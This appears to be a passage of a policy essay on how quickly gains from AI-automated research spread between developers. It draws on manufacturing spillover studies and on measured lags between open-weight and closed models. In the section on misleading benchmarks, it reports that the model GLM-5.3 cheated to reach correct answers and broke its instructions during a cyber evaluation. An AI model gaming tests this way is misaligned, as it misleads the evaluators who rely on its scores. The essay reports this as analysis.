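# If AI self-improvement gains spread quickly: what follows for racing, restraint and pause proposals

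## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies use their existing models to help build new ones. These models write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas. Using AI systems to design, test and train better AI systems is usually called automated AI research. Since a better model can do more of the next round of research, a company that automates the work first might improve its models faster than its rivals can, and keep doing so. Or its gains might reach those rivals within months, through publications, departing staff, copied outputs or theft, and its lead would keep shrinking. Which of these happens affects how much companies and countries gain by racing, what one of them achieves by slowing down alone, and what an agreement to pause AI development could do.

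Both views have defenders. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, so a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is firmer. It argues that more computing power lets a company run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that the loop tightens as models take over the research. Both texts argue for American export controls on AI chips, and the case for those controls is stronger if a lead lasts. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, describes faster gains. It argues that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically more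 advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips, provided that software improves faster than further improvements get harder to find.

Parker Whitfill argued the opposite in a short forum post. Suppose a company trains a model that helps to train a second, and the second helps to train a third. A fast follower could use the third to train a fourth and take the lead without paying for any of the earlier steps. Replies to the post questioned whether the follower would have access to the third model. A company could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell only weaker or narrower ones, or cap how much outsiders can run. Another reply pointed out that someone might steal the model anyway. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported in 2025 that companies had little reason to hide their best work, because investors wanted to see a technical edge. But Tom Davidson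 of Forethought told the publication that this could change once internal systems drive most research progress.

### What AI research consists of

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. AI research is largely a search for ways to train a better model with the same number of operations, or an equally good one with fewer.

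An improvement to an AI model starts with an idea, such as a change to the model's internal structure, to the data, or to the way training rewards good answers. Somebody codes the change, tries it on a small model and studies the result. If it looks promising, the team tries it on a larger one. Small experiments mainly take time to code, and teams remove most bugs at this stage, according to *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers. Small tests can mislead, though, because some algorithms that fail at small scale work at large scale. The full training run comes last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei. Companies also spend heavily on chips for the experiments that come before such a run.

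Amodei calls the results of this work "compute multipliers". If it costs $10 million to train a model that solves 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks, an idea with a multiplier of two reduces that cost to $5 million. Companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about two, and very occasionally one of about ten. Together these raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given capability takes less training compute. Because a multiplier is an idea, a rival that learns it can in principle apply it to its own training runs.

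*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), divides the work of building AI into four levels. Software and hardware engineering is at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), with strategy and leadership at the top. AI has advanced furthest at the lower levels. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company also tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

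The record is more mixed on the upper rungs. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

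Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its staff asked various models for a next step, giving them only what had come before. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Later in 2026, people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November.

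Nobody knows how far the automation of AI research will go. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, some experts expected each gain to speed up the next. Others expected the tasks AI cannot do to limit overall progress, a pattern engineers know as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has met a mild case of this because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Leader, follower and the loop between models

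The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. The public frontier is the most capable models that have been released. The two differ because companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer trying to catch up. These roles can change, and in Whitfill's example the two developers swap them.

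Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement. AISI and Anthropic reserve the term for the extreme case, in which the process needs no people. The looser meaning is more useful for the question of leads, since a loop that still includes people can also let one company pull ahead of the rest. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert lists three requirements for a runaway loop: models must be able to keep producing further models, each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and no friction may build up. He accepts that models are now central to their own development but doubts the rest, because adding more agents brings more repetition and people still decide who gets the computing power.

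Diffusion is the spread of a capability or method, by any route, from the developer that had it first to others. A spillover, a term from economics, is narrower. It is the part of one developer's research that makes progress easier for another developer that hasn't paid for it. Licensing a patented technique for a fee is paid diffusion, whereas a published paper that saves a rival six months of failed experiments is a spillover. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between the two because the follower may pay for the outputs, but at a price that was set for ordinary customers and need not cover the value of the underlying research. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives followers even more, since anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

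### Three things that "diffusion" can mean

People use the word for at least three processes, and these can run at very different speeds.

One is the spread of a method, in which a rival learns how the leader got its result (the training recipe, the data, the trick that made a large run stable) and can do the same. Leaders guard this kind of knowledge. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently the company thinks others could learn useful methods from a written report.

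A capability spreads when a rival's model becomes able to do what the leader's model does, by whatever means. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are meant to measure this.

The word can also mean the spread of a usable product into offices, armies and homes. Anthropic uses it this way when it writes that the world is still early in the diffusion of today's models into the wider economy. Its paper on China treats "intelligence", domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts of the competition. A country with slightly weaker models could still gain an advantage by putting them to work sooner.

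A case from early 2025 shows why the distinction matters. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason step by step before answering. Users could see the answer but not the full reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei judged to have essentially replicated o1 at a similar scale and with similar results. So the capability had spread, at least for mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks with checkable answers.

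It is harder to say whether the method had spread. Several companies were already using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) to produce reasoning. We cannot tell from matching scores whether DeepSeek knew OpenAI's specific method or developed its own. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation, but Amodei took no position on such reports. He thought the reinforcement learning step was probably cheap for anyone who already had a strong base model, as DeepSeek did, and that this was temporary because the technique was still new.

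R1 drew enormous public attention, partly because it showed users its reasoning. Yet Amodei maintained that Claude was far better at practical coding and in its manner with users, neither of which a crude average of scores measures. Lambert argues that in research generally, the model that is more accurate on paper is often not the one people find more productive. A rival's model with equal scores may therefore be less useful than it appears.

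What a follower can do next depends on which of these it has. A follower with only the scores has caught up with one model, and must start again when the leader releases another. A follower that has the method can build on it, if it also has the chips. Automated research complicates this, because the capability may be AI research itself. A follower that obtains such a model can use it to look for methods, even without knowing how the leader made it. Whitfill's argument relies on this, and it is why the choice between selling a model and keeping it in-house matters more here than in most industries.

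### Lag and capability gap

Lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the two on a given date, measured in points on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score by the institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Lag and gap can move in opposite directions. The example that follows uses a made-up scale and two dates a year apart, with the leader's research speeding up just after the first date.

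| | First date | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace, points per month | 1 | 3 |
| Leader's score | 100 | 136 |
| Follower's score | 94 | 124 |
| Lag | 6 months | 4 months |
| Capability gap | 6 points | 12 points |

At the first date, the leader had passed the follower's score of 94 points six months earlier. At the second, it had passed the follower's score of 124 four months earlier, so the follower was closer in time but twice as far behind in what its model could do. As long as the leader's pace is steady, the gap in points equals that pace multiplied by the lag. The lag can also grow while the gap shrinks. If the leader had slowed to half a point a month, it would have stood at 106 after the year, and a follower at 102 would have been eight months but only four points behind.

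This matters because automation changes the pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous speed. If a leader's pace doubles and its followers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in power doubles. A finding that followers are "only a few months behind" is therefore compatible with either a small or a very large gap in power.

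Secrecy also distorts the measured lag. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes and releases an equal one in July. Outsiders see a lag of three months, but the true lag is six. If the rival also delays its releases, the error shrinks, and if it delays them longer than the leader does, outsiders overestimate the lag.

### From the speed of spread to the value of restraint

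Amodei and Whitfill disagree about one step in a longer chain of reasoning. That chain starts with the factual question of how fast gains in AI research reach other developers, and by what routes. Other industries and the measured lags between AI models offer some evidence on this.

Fast spread does not by itself determine whether a lead survives. A follower that receives every improvement three months late may stay three months behind for years, and if the leader's research is accelerating, the gap in points will grow. To catch up, the follower needs something more, such as a leader that slows down, access to the leader's best model, or good ideas of its own.

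The fast spread of gains can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to take risks. If a lead soon disappears, being first is worth less, so there is less reason to take risks for it. But fast spread also keeps rivals close, and Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race puts companies under more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures.

Restraint takes several forms. A pause stops frontier development for a time, while pacing limits its speed. Restraint is unilateral when one company or country slows or stops while its rivals continue. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verified pause among several developers, but holds that a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change who is in front. That would be true if rivals could advance on their own, but rivals that depend largely on the leader's discoveries would also slow down once they had used up those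 it had already made.

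## How quickly research results leak between firms in other industries

Most of the evidence on how fast companies learn from one another's research comes from manufacturing, and much of it dates from the 1980s and 1990s. It is useful for AI mainly because it separates how soon a rival finds out what a company has done from how long the rival then needs to do the same.

### How soon rivals find out

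In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast technical information leaks to rival firms, using data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a new product or process. They knew within about a year how the finished product or process worked in detail.

Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, used a 2014 survey with similar questions for small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, Belgium. Of 423 firms that did research, 65 per cent said that important decisions about it had leaked to competitors, and 46 per cent said that someone had imitated their products or processes in the previous ten years. Leaks took 15 months on average, and imitations appeared 19 months after the original went on sale. Firms whose decisions had leaked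 were 17 percentage points more likely to face imitation. The leak time is close to what Mansfield found, although three decades of digital technology might have shortened it.

These timings are rough. Only 82 of the Flemish firms put a figure on the speed of leaks, and in trial interviews managers found the question hard to answer. Small Belgian firms may also attract less attention from rivals than large American ones, which could hide a real speed-up. Both surveys relied on the firms whose results had leaked, which can't report leaks they never noticed and may mistake a rival's independent discovery for a copy.

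### What it costs to copy

A rival that knows about an innovation still has to reproduce it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study in which he, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost and time of imitating 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Cost covered all spending needed to bring the imitation to market, including research, factory equipment and the start of marketing. Time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the product going on sale. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long.

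The spread around these averages was wide. For about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had long experience with related products that its rivals lacked. Patents raised imitation costs by a median of only 11 per cent, and rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. One weakness of the study is that 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates.

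Together, the leak times and the imitation times suggest how far behind an imitator arrives. Suppose an innovator takes 30 months from first research to launch, and a rival needs 70 per cent of that, or 21 months. If the rival hears of the project 15 months in and starts at once, it launches in month 36, six months behind. If it starts only a year after the launch, once the details are out, it launches in month 63, 33 months behind. The lag equals the delay before the rival starts, minus the 30 per cent of development time that it saves. A rival that starts early would probably save less than this, because it has to work without the details. Even so, the starting date matters a great deal, and a leader may gain more by hiding that a project exists than by hiding how it works.

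Learning of a result is quicker and cheaper than reproducing it, because the useful information can be very brief. Once a rival knows that an approach works, it can skip the ones that failed, which may have taken up most of the innovator's time. But the rival must still get the approach to work with its own people and equipment, and much of the knowledge this requires is never written down.

How much a rival can learn from outside also depends on whether the innovation is a product or a process. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers across 130 lines of business, who rated ways of learning about a competitor's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, taking the product apart scored 4.8, against 4.1 for hiring the innovator's researchers and 3.6 for talking to its employees.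 For new processes, taking the product apart scored 4.1, since a finished product shows less about how it was made. The managers also thought secrecy protected processes better than products. In 67 of the 130 lines of business, a head start was the best protection for a new process, with an average score of 5.4, while patents scored about 3.

### What a firm has to learn for itself

Chip manufacturing is a good example of knowledge that firms gain by doing the work. Early in the life of a new chip, a factory may have to discard as much as 90 per cent of its output. As staff fine-tune the process, that share can fall below 10 per cent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much of this learning reaches other firms, using prices and the quarterly shipments of 32 producers for seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and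 1992. Costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's experience doubled. They defined experience as the firm's own output to date plus a fraction of everyone else's:

experience = own output + α × (other firms' output in the same country) + γ × (output in other countries)

α and γ measure how much a firm learns from a rival's making a chip compared with making one itself, where 0 means nothing and 1 means just as much. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned over three times as much from its own production as from a rival's. Whether the rival was at home or abroad made no clear difference.

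However, rivals' combined output was usually so large that a firm gained more experience from it than from its own production. Suppose the leader has made 20 million chips, a follower 10 million and other firms 30 million. If a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much experience as one of the firm's own, the leader has the equivalent of 32 million chips of experience and the follower 25 million. The follower's unit cost would then be about 8 per cent above the leader's, compared with 25 per cent without spillovers.

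Whether a lead lasts depends partly on whether experience with one generation of a product helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it helped only weakly, and in only two of the seven generations, which suggests that a leader had to earn most of its advantage again each time. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip and also found that firms learned mainly from their own production and that the nationality of rivals mattered little. But he found that learning carried over from each generation to the next. The two studies therefore disagree on the point most relevant to AI, where each model helps to build its successor.

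Both results rest on indirect evidence of learning. Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. They also could not tell how learning spread between firms, because joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and engineers swapping tips would all have looked the same in their data.

A firm needs some expertise of its own to use what others have found. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Their name for this ability, absorptive capacity, is now the usual one. They had pointed out in an article the year before that a firm's research both produces new findings and makes the firm better at using other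 people's. A firm that gave up its own research to rely on its rivals' would therefore gradually lose the ability to use their results.

In line with this idea, Mansfield reports that firms and countries that spend heavily on research in a field tend to be quick to adopt what others invent there, though they may also be quick for other reasons, such as having more money. DeepSeek before R1 is a similar case in AI, since Amodei thought the reasoning step was cheap only for a company that already had a strong base model.

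### How far research travels and who gains from it

Borders matter to the spread of research in general, even though they don't in the chip industry. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, tracked this spread through patents' citations of earlier patents. They compared actual citations with a control rate that allowed for clustering, since companies in the same field are often near each other and would make some local citations even if distance had no effect. Citations were still more likely to come from the same country, state and, above all, metropolitan area. They found that this local advantage faded very slowly, and that more basic inventions spread no faster than others.

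Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, because patent examiners add some of them and they don't capture unpatented know-how. Still, the contrast with memory chips is plausible. A few dozen firms making nearly identical chips had strong reason to watch each other across borders, while patents as a whole cover thousands of firms with little reason to follow distant research. The leading AI developers look more like the chip makers in this respect.

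A firm can also lose from a rival's research, because a rival with a better product takes its customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates this loss from the gain in knowledge. It estimates each effect in data on American companies, using the fact that firms that work on similar technologies do not always sell in the same markets. Research spending can also rise at several firms at once because their whole field has become promising, which would look like a spillover. The paper therefore uses changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter a firm's research spending for reasons unrelated to its field.

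The knowledge gains clearly outweighed the losses, and the return on research to the economy as a whole was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms passed on less, since they tended to work in technological niches. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers about as large as in the mid-1980s. These estimates measure how much knowledge spills over, but a large spillover can still take years to arrive.

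### How well the findings carry over to AI

None of these studies covers AI developers, and their timings in months probably transfer least well to AI. In the 1981 study, imitation could include building a pilot plant and starting up a production line, which a change to training code does not require. The 70 per cent ratio may also be too high for AI, because a follower that knows what worked can skip many of the leader's experiments. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, much less than the 15 months that the Flemish firms reported for news of a research decision to leak. This is a single case, and DeepSeek may have found its method independently. But if independent discovery is that quick, a leader gains little from preventing leaks.

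AI spillovers should be large because the main developers train similar models in similar ways. In the analysis by Bloom and colleagues, the firms that gain from each other's research are those with similar technologies. AI developers also sell to many of the same customers, so they have more to lose from each other's research too. The semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s is a precedent, since each advance built on earlier ones. Levin and colleagues suggest that its rapid progress might have been impossible if the law had strongly protected individual inventions.

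Staff carry knowledge between firms by talking and by changing jobs. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 managers in the American specialty steel industry and found that 83 per cent had given technical information to colleagues at other steel firms in the period covered. In one case, a superintendent could not get a new casting machine to run, so he phoned an acquaintance at a direct competitor, who helped him fix it. Staff shared information expecting favours in return, and Schrader argues that this does their employers little harm as long as the information does not affect what the firms compete on. By that reasoning, AI engineers might share a fix for a hardware fault quite freely, but would be much more careful with a method that halves the cost of training.

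Employers can partly limit the knowledge that departing staff take with them. In the semiconductor industry, Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) found that departing inventors took less knowledge to their new employers if the old one had a reputation for suing over patents. The effect was about as strong in California, which is known for the open exchange of knowledge between firms, as in other states. AI companies' methods therefore won't necessarily spread just because the companies are based there.

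It is harder to say how much rivals learn from querying a model. In the ratings that Levin and colleagues collected, taking a product apart is one of the better ways to learn from it. But a customer who sends questions to a model on its developer's servers sees only the answers, which reveal more about what the model can do than about how the developer trained it. Developers can also limit what the answers reveal, as OpenAI did when it hid o1's full reasoning. Mansfield mentions that electronics firms similarly sealed products in epoxy resin to deter imitators.

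Secrecy should slow the spread of training methods in particular, because a training recipe is a process, and research managers thought secrecy worked best for protecting processes. The economist Evgenii Fadeev finds that even partner companies have become more selective about sharing knowledge since 2000, and that greater reliance on trade secrets can explain the decline in sharing.

Expensive experiments also slow followers down. A follower can quickly check an idea it has heard about in a small test, but a company may attempt only a few large runs a year. The memory chip studies are the closest comparison. If learning from large runs resembles learning in a chip factory, a developer learns several times as much from its own large run as from a rival's. A follower that cannot afford many large runs would then fall behind in know-how even if it heard about every new idea.

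All this evidence concerns research done by people, and automation could either slow the spread of results or speed it up. AI agents don't take jobs at competitors or trade advice with friends there, so a company that hands its research to agents may leak less through its staff. But absorptive capacity has so far depended largely on what a firm's own people know, and a follower that can rent a strong model may be able to buy some of that expertise.

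## How far followers trail the AI frontier

Researchers usually measure the lag between AI developers by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed, so this comparison captures much of the gap between leaders and followers. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and seven months. But they all rely on released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released.

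### How Epoch AI calculates a lag

The ECI puts models on one scale even though they were tested on different benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as an exam board does when candidates take different exams. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI used these scores to calculate a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

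1. They found the open-weight model with the highest score of any available on that day.
2. They looked back through the models that had held the highest score overall, and found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. They counted the days since that date, and then averaged the counts for the whole period.

The second step needs a significance test because ECI scores are uncertain. A model may score a point higher than another only because of which benchmarks it was tested on. Edwards and Emberson therefore created new datasets by sampling at random from Epoch's full set of benchmark scores, with some scores repeated and others left out, and recalculated every model's ECI on each one. They treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This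 is generous to followers, since a model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level.

The measured lag depends heavily on the rule for catching up, as Kimi K2.6 shows. This open-weight model, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so if catching up means having the higher score, Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind on 28 May. The lag would be only 112 days if beating a model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations were enough, and Kimi K2.6 did so against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) but not against GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), which came out on 5 February.

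On average, the best open-weight models were four months behind under the 5 per cent rule, and six months behind if they had to score higher. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap do not match well. Between August 2025 and April 2026 the highest score rose from 150.0 to 159.4, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, closing an 8-point gap would take roughly seven months; for the lag to be four months, the frontier would have to move at 2 points a month. The main reason for the mismatch is probably that the 5 per cent rule resolves uncertainty about the time lag in followers' favour, while the gap in points is based on unadjusted scores. The stricter estimate of six months therefore matches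 the gap better. The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier moves, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

An earlier estimate by Emberson for Epoch AI, published in October 2025 and covering the period from January 2023, put the average lag at 3.5 months (rounded down to three in the headline) and the average gap at 7 points. The 90 per cent confidence intervals were wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points, partly because the lag varied so much. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B drew level with the best closed model in 2024 and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

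Epoch describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one, but this is weak evidence that followers have fallen further behind. The 2026 estimate of four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the method also changed. The first estimate averaged over capability levels, while the second averaged over days, which gives more weight to long periods without a new open-weight model.

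### Measurements since then

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's parameters. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Among older models, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

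By 3 December the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, and then drops. Suppose a follower releases a model every three months, each two months behind the frontier at release. Its lag then rises from two months to five before the next release, and averages three and a half. Epoch's averages include this waiting time and lags measured at release do not, so the same follower can have a lag of two months by one measure and three and a half by the other.

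The same cycle makes trends easy to misread. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extrapolated the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found open-weight models three months behind on a related index. Dborin himself had doubted the forecast. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and almost flat for the whole period.

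Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it would take a skilled person, and a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, fitted trends to METR's data and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. The closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months, so this lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The open-weight models' horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued. Mozilla also reports that the gap on the ECI was 5 points on 1 September 2026, down from Epoch's average of 8, but a figure from a single date can understate the usual gap if it falls just after a strong open-weight release.

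Comparing countries gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch counted a model as level if it came within one ECI point. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The average is twice Epoch's first estimate for open-weight models, partly because that estimate also counted American open-weight models such as Llama.

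The lag among the leading American companies is much shorter. In the scores that Edwards and Emberson used, Google took the lead in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. Google led by about 3.5 points in November, but the margin at each of the three later changes was only about a point, well within the margin of error. The leader's closest rival is thus usually some weeks behind, at least on public scores. If the leader fears being overtaken, that gap matters more for its decisions than its lead over the best open-weight model.

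### Cyber skills

The lag may also depend on the skill. Several groups have measured it for cyberattacks, where a lag gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty.

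The second kind of test is a simulated attack on a whole network. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. The test also can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for that step or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. Using both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

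That narrowing came before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

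Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, within five months of Anthropic announcing that model. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and they claim similar strengths rather than equal performance. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI. A follower can therefore acquire a dangerous ability well before it matches the model that first had it.

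Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, also includes a test of an everyday skill, reasoning about 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the overall frontier on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
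| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and earlier closed ones on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months, previously 6 to 10 |
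| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models on an Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

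These estimates show no common trend. The lag shrank in AISI's estimates and grew slightly in Epoch's, while Dborin's average stayed the same. All of them put followers less than a year behind, much closer than the typical imitator in the manufacturing studies.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Edwards and Emberson think their method probably understates the lag. One reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. A plausible explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public benchmarks, which might mean training on similar tasks or repeatedly changing the model until its score goes up. A follower with limited money has good reason to do this, because high scores attract users and investors.

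Nobody has established how many months this adds to the lag. The furniture test gives a hint, since developers have little reason to train for it and the lag there was longer than on the general index. But it tests only one unusual skill, and closed models might simply be better with pictures.

Models can also answer correctly without the skill a test is meant to measure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes the security company Irregular's evaluation of the model's cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 succeeded in multistage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions. Such cheating distorts the measured lag only if followers' models cheat more than leaders' models, or if testers catch followers' models less often.

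*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark is a product of its time. Once the leader scores close to 100 per cent on an old test, its score can barely rise, so followers will seem to catch up however far ahead it really is. On a very new test, the older models may all score near zero, which makes it hard to tell when the leader passed a given level. The ECI reduces these problems by joining old and new benchmarks on one scale, but what a point represents then depends on the statistical model that joins them. A gap of 8 points in 2026 may therefore not be the same difference in ability as 8 points in 2023.

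Missing scores can make the estimated gap too large or too small. Epoch can rate a model only when enough public benchmark results exist for it. In October 2025 it lacked enough results for two strong open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and noted that the gap probably looked larger than it was. Missing scores for closed models make the gap look smaller than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

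### The public frontier and the internal one

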